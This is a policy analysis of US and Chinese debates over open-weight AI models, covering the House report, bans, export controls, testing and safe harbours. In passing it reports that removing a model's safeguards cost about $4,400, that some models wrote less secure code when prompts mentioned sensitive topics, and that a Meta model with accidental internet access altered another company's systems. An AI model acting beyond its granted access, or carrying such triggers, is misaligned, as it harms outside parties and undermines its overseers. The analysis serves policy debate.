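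On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in defence of open models. Meta and Microsoft signed it, and OpenAI joined later. The legal affairs site Lawfare counted more than 230 other companies and organizations among the signatories. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban protectionist and ineffective, but disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). He wanted limits on chip exports to China, action against distillation, and stronger safety tests for both open and closed models.

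In August, the White House went over its new testing framework with technology companies. Under the framework, developers can volunteer advanced models for government review before release, but it does not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House has not published the framework. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) links to a report that the government withheld a seven-page version, dated 31 July, in a lawsuit.

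The exemption appears to cover Chinese open models as well as American ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said a voluntary cooperation scheme was never the right tool for Kimi K3. He said officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

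In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), reported that officials were considering making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, but that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

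### The House report

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They had spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as case studies. They made five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
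- Low cost, customization and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, and American firms also sell Chinese developers training data.
- China publishes weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on it, and its companies have begun to charge some users.
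- The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss ways in which they behave differently.

The first finding is well supported. Bot Mutiny, citing the committees' evidence, reports that Airbnb's assistant runs on customized Qwen models and handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a Kimi base, which the public learned only after an independent developer recognized it. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs.

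The evidence of dependence is weaker. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei's network equipment, and the chairmen argue that Chinese models may be harder to remove because people can rename them and build them into other products. But DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although replacing one that was part of a larger system could take up to six months.

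The cyber evidence is more worrying. An American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which dates from April. The chairmen conclude that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in this field. Five months is close to six, but an ability Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release was free to download by the autumn. The committees also cite an estimate that cutting the Z.ai model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost $4,400.

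The chairmen also point to South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence of harm than a laboratory test, but it doesn't show how much the published weights mattered, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models as a service.

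The report has 12 recommendations. The main ones, as listed by Bot Mutiny and by Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, are to:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative
- create a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" for products
- bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure
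- test Chinese models systematically.

The chairmen also asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing power and to have agencies use their products. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* names Inkling among the American models already available. Before Amazon released Ergo, the committees had found that the best American open-weight model placed tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

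### Chinese models or open models?

The House report contains objections to open weights and objections to Chinese origin. The first kind should apply equally to Inkling, and the second to a Chinese model that nobody can download.

Safeguards could be removed for $4,400 because the model's weights were open. A criminal could do the same to an equally capable American open-weight model, so an American open-weight initiative would not solve this problem and might add to it. An American alternative would help with the complaints about distillation, political influence and dependence on Beijing, which concern the models' Chinese origin.

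Open weights reduce the data risk of using Chinese models, because a company doesn't have to send customer records to a service in China and trust whoever runs it. Airbnb, for example, told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, replies that risks remain even when a company runs the models on its own machines. His concern is reasonable, since the report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

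A company with the weights can look for such faults and retrain the model. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, uses a Qwen model that it says it "substantially retrained" to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. Retraining may still leave a hidden trigger in place, so relying on it makes more sense for a customer-service assistant than for software that controls a power grid.

### Where can a rule take hold?

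A restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it destroys. If it stops a share *m* of misuse and a share *u* of useful work, that means

m × harm > u × benefit, or harm / benefit > u / m

Before a model's weights are published, the developer holds the only copies, so a ban stops all use of the model. The ban is justified if the model's harm would exceed its benefit. After publication, honest companies will obey a ban but criminals with copies can ignore it, so the ban is harder to justify. If, hypothetically, it stopped 80% of useful work and 20% of misuse, the model's harm would have to be more than four times its benefit to justify the ban.

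A rule that applies before release is therefore the most effective, but a government can impose it only on developers within its power. The US government could have stopped Thinking Machines Lab from publishing Inkling, but not Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3. Blocking only American releases could also backfire. An article in the law and security journal Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups cannot build frontier models and will build on open ones, so they would turn to Chinese models if American ones were unavailable.

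Governments could also act through cloud companies and download sites. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban could reach people who get weights from Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers. Such a ban would work best for the largest models, because few people can run them at home. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, for example, fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight. But a foreign host could still offer Kimi K3, and people can run small models on a laptop.

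Making hosts liable could amount to a ban. No host can guarantee that a model contains no hidden trigger, so a cautious company might drop every Chinese model rather than accept unlimited liability. Hosts could more easily meet a narrower duty to remove models that have failed a public test and to act on reports of abuse.

Procurement rules can work even after copies of a model have spread online, because a government can still refuse to buy products that use it. But the buyer has to know what a product contains. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. Derivatives make this harder, and a ban on "Chinese-developed" models has to specify whether it covers them. Composer 2, for example, is an American product built on Chinese weights. Inkling's weights are American, but it was trained partly on data generated by Kimi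 K2.5, a Chinese model.

Export controls are poorly suited to published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish, so controls can work only at the right chokepoints. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch it off after publishing it. If the developer had to check each person before a download, it would no longer be offering open access, as another article in Just Security points out.

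The Entity List is also a weak way to restrict American access to Chinese open-weight models. It controls what people may export to a company, and downloading the company's published files sends it nothing. Z.ai is already on the list, and Americans can still download its GLM models, although Axios reported that listing a Chinese developer would effectively cut off American access to its models without a licence. Sanctions could go further by forbidding contracts and payments, but the 1977 law behind them exempts "informational materials", and a company could argue that free weights qualify.

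Controls on chips act before a model exists, and chips are physical goods that officials can count. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. They also argue that this shortage is one reason for China's openness, because developers around the world can improve a published model and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. Chip controls may therefore slow the development of Chinese models while encouraging their makers to publish them.

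Governments can also regulate the users of open-weight models, for example by requiring companies to disclose which models they use. Disclosure costs little and leaves companies free to choose their models. It would work best on well-known companies that care about their reputation, such as Airbnb, but it would not stop criminals. A company can also disclose only what it knows, and it may not know that a supplier's model is a modified version of Kimi.

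### The case for and against each policy

MacCarthy argues for mandatory testing of all powerful models. In his view, publishing weights is a business decision that shouldn't excuse a developer from reducing foreseeable risks. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a safety test, a contractor's mistake gave the model access to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy says that version should face the same tests.

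The government should test open models with their safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. The usual objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, but the results of a test without safeguards would still hold after release. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distilling it. This understates the difference, since the provider of a closed model can monitor a fine-tuned version and shut it down.

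A mandatory test also needs a consequence for failure. MacCarthy would ban models that fail and require hosting sites to enforce the ban. He accepts that copies would survive but thinks driving them underground would deter ordinary users, as bans on guns and other contraband do. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike guns, model files are easy to copy. A ban would probably deter careless users and amateurs more than a well-equipped criminal group, so it would be most useful against harms that amateurs could cause with a model's help.

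The best argument for limiting Chinese models is that switching to another model is cheap now but could become expensive once thousands of products use them. Limiting their use in federal contracts and critical infrastructure would address this problem where a fault would matter most. A general ban is harder to justify because it would also take cheap models away from firms that use them for tasks like summarizing support calls.

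A legal safe harbour would protect open developers from some lawsuits over what others do with their models, if the developers met set conditions. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have offered similar protection to any developer, by allowing certification from an approved private body as a defence against some injury claims. The argument for a safe harbour is strongest for universities and small companies, which cannot supervise strangers who modify their models or afford years of litigation. If they stop publishing, users will turn to foreign models whose developers American courts can hardly reach.

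A safe harbour for developers could leave victims with nobody to sue, since whoever modified the model may be anonymous or have no money. Without conditions, it would just shift the cost of accidents to the victims. The law could instead require developers to test the model after hostile retraining, publish the results and warn users about known faults, and remove the protection from any developer that hid a danger. Those conditions would encourage testing by open developers that the August framework does not call for.

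Opponents of special rules argue that governments should punish misuse, which is already illegal, rather than regulate the technology. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends a healthy mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely, and an end to export controls that fail to achieve their aims. This position suits models that add little to what people can already do, but it is less convincing for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, because punishment would come too late. The 2024 advice to monitor open models was meant to detect when the evidence changed, so it does not support leaving them alone forever either.

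### Who would gain?

Nearly everyone in the American debate has money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and lose customers to cheap open ones. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that these labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models.

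OpenAI signed the industry letter, but one of its strategists called open weights "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models, a claim Truth on the Market responded to. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear government control over which models companies can offer, after having to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Amodei opposes a ban, but the measures he prefers would also help Anthropic. Limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese rivals, and mandatory testing would burden it less than a small open developer because it already tests its models.

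Chip and cloud companies have the opposite incentive. Nvidia sells processors to anyone who runs a model, and Forlini notes that open models could give it new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic build their own chips. Microsoft rents out computers that run open models and would bear some of the cost if hosts were held liable. The software company Replit also signed the letter, and its president said that Chinese models could put pressure on prices.

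These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show who is right. Amodei and Huang disagree about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, and only evidence about how fast defenders and attackers use new models can settle that.

### China's own debate

Chinese officials have more power over the strongest open-weight models than American officials do, because most of the developers are in China. Graham Webster of Stanford University infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Chinese officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, since they could have stopped their release and did not.

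Chinese officials have several reasons to support openness besides the shortage of chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes Chinese policy as prioritizing manufacturing productivity and industry-specific models, and companies can adapt open weights to these uses. Having the weights also lets the Chinese government, banks and armed forces run models offline on secret data, with no provider able to cut them off. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor who argues that other countries using Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

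Even so, China may limit what its companies publish. At a roundtable convened by a court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the authorities, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid the publication of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the ban on weights that could help find computer flaws would cover almost any strong coding model.

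None of this had become law by August, but officials had begun to act on it. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, with options up to barring public release. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that nine days after Reuters revealed the meetings, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Webster points out that Xi also called for security and control in the same speech, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

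Webster doubts that fear of dissent would lead to a ban, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely. A serious cyberattack on Chinese systems or a demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen seems more likely to prompt one. Officials may also expect American developers, whose models are ahead, to run into new dangers first, which would give China time to react.

In August, Webster asked whether Beijing would allow the release of a model as capable as Mythos. If the September assessment of Z.ai's model is right, Beijing has already allowed the release of one that is as capable at least at writing exploits. In October, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro a month later, so the prediction had not yet come true.

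Companies may close their models before the government requires them to. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model for its own service. It later published the weights of the corresponding Qwen 3.8 model, but asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. The House report notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### International advice

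No international body can order a country to restrict open weights. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts recognize that open-weight models are valuable for research and for people with few resources. They also warn that a release can't be undone, that safeguards can be removed, and that use can go unmonitored. They describe the evidence and leave the choice of policy to governments.

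The United Nations has a panel with a similar role, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in 2025, with 40 members and a mandate to produce reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can help governments agree on what open models can do, which would make common tests easier to design, but it cannot set a limit.

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and offers developing countries access to models. In July, 29 countries became founding members. They would be worse off if China closed its best models, and they have little reason to support an American ban.

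MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could still agree on narrow limits for models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because both countries would suffer from such attacks. He argues that Washington would have more to bargain with if every model, open or closed, had to pass safety tests before entering the American market. Washington would first have to drop the exemption it gave open models in August.
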